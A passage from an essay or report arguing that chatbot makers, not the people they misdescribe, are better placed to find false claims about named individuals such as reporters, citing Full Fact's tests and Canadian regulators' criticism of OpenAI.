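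Publishing a correction does not guarantee that chatbots will use it. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and some models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published fact-checks of it. A newspaper's note about one reporter would probably attract fewer links and less attention than those fact-checks did.

All of this puts the burden on the person harmed. Suppose a reporter checks five chatbots four times a year, asking each of three questions ten times. That makes 600 answers a year, which would take 20 hours to check at two minutes each. Even then, she could miss a false insinuation that appeared in only one answer in 500. A newsroom could automate the checks for its whole staff, but a freelancer would have to do them alone.

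The companies are better placed to do this work, because they can test their own systems on thousands of names before release. The Canadian regulators criticised OpenAI for launching ChatGPT without first establishing how accurate it was about people, and for fixing systemic problems only as they came to light. Binns and Edwards see limits in remedies that each person must pursue alone, and suggest a more systemic approach. A company would still need the reporter for facts that only she can supply, such as which of two people with the same name she is, but it could find most invented articles and dead links without her.
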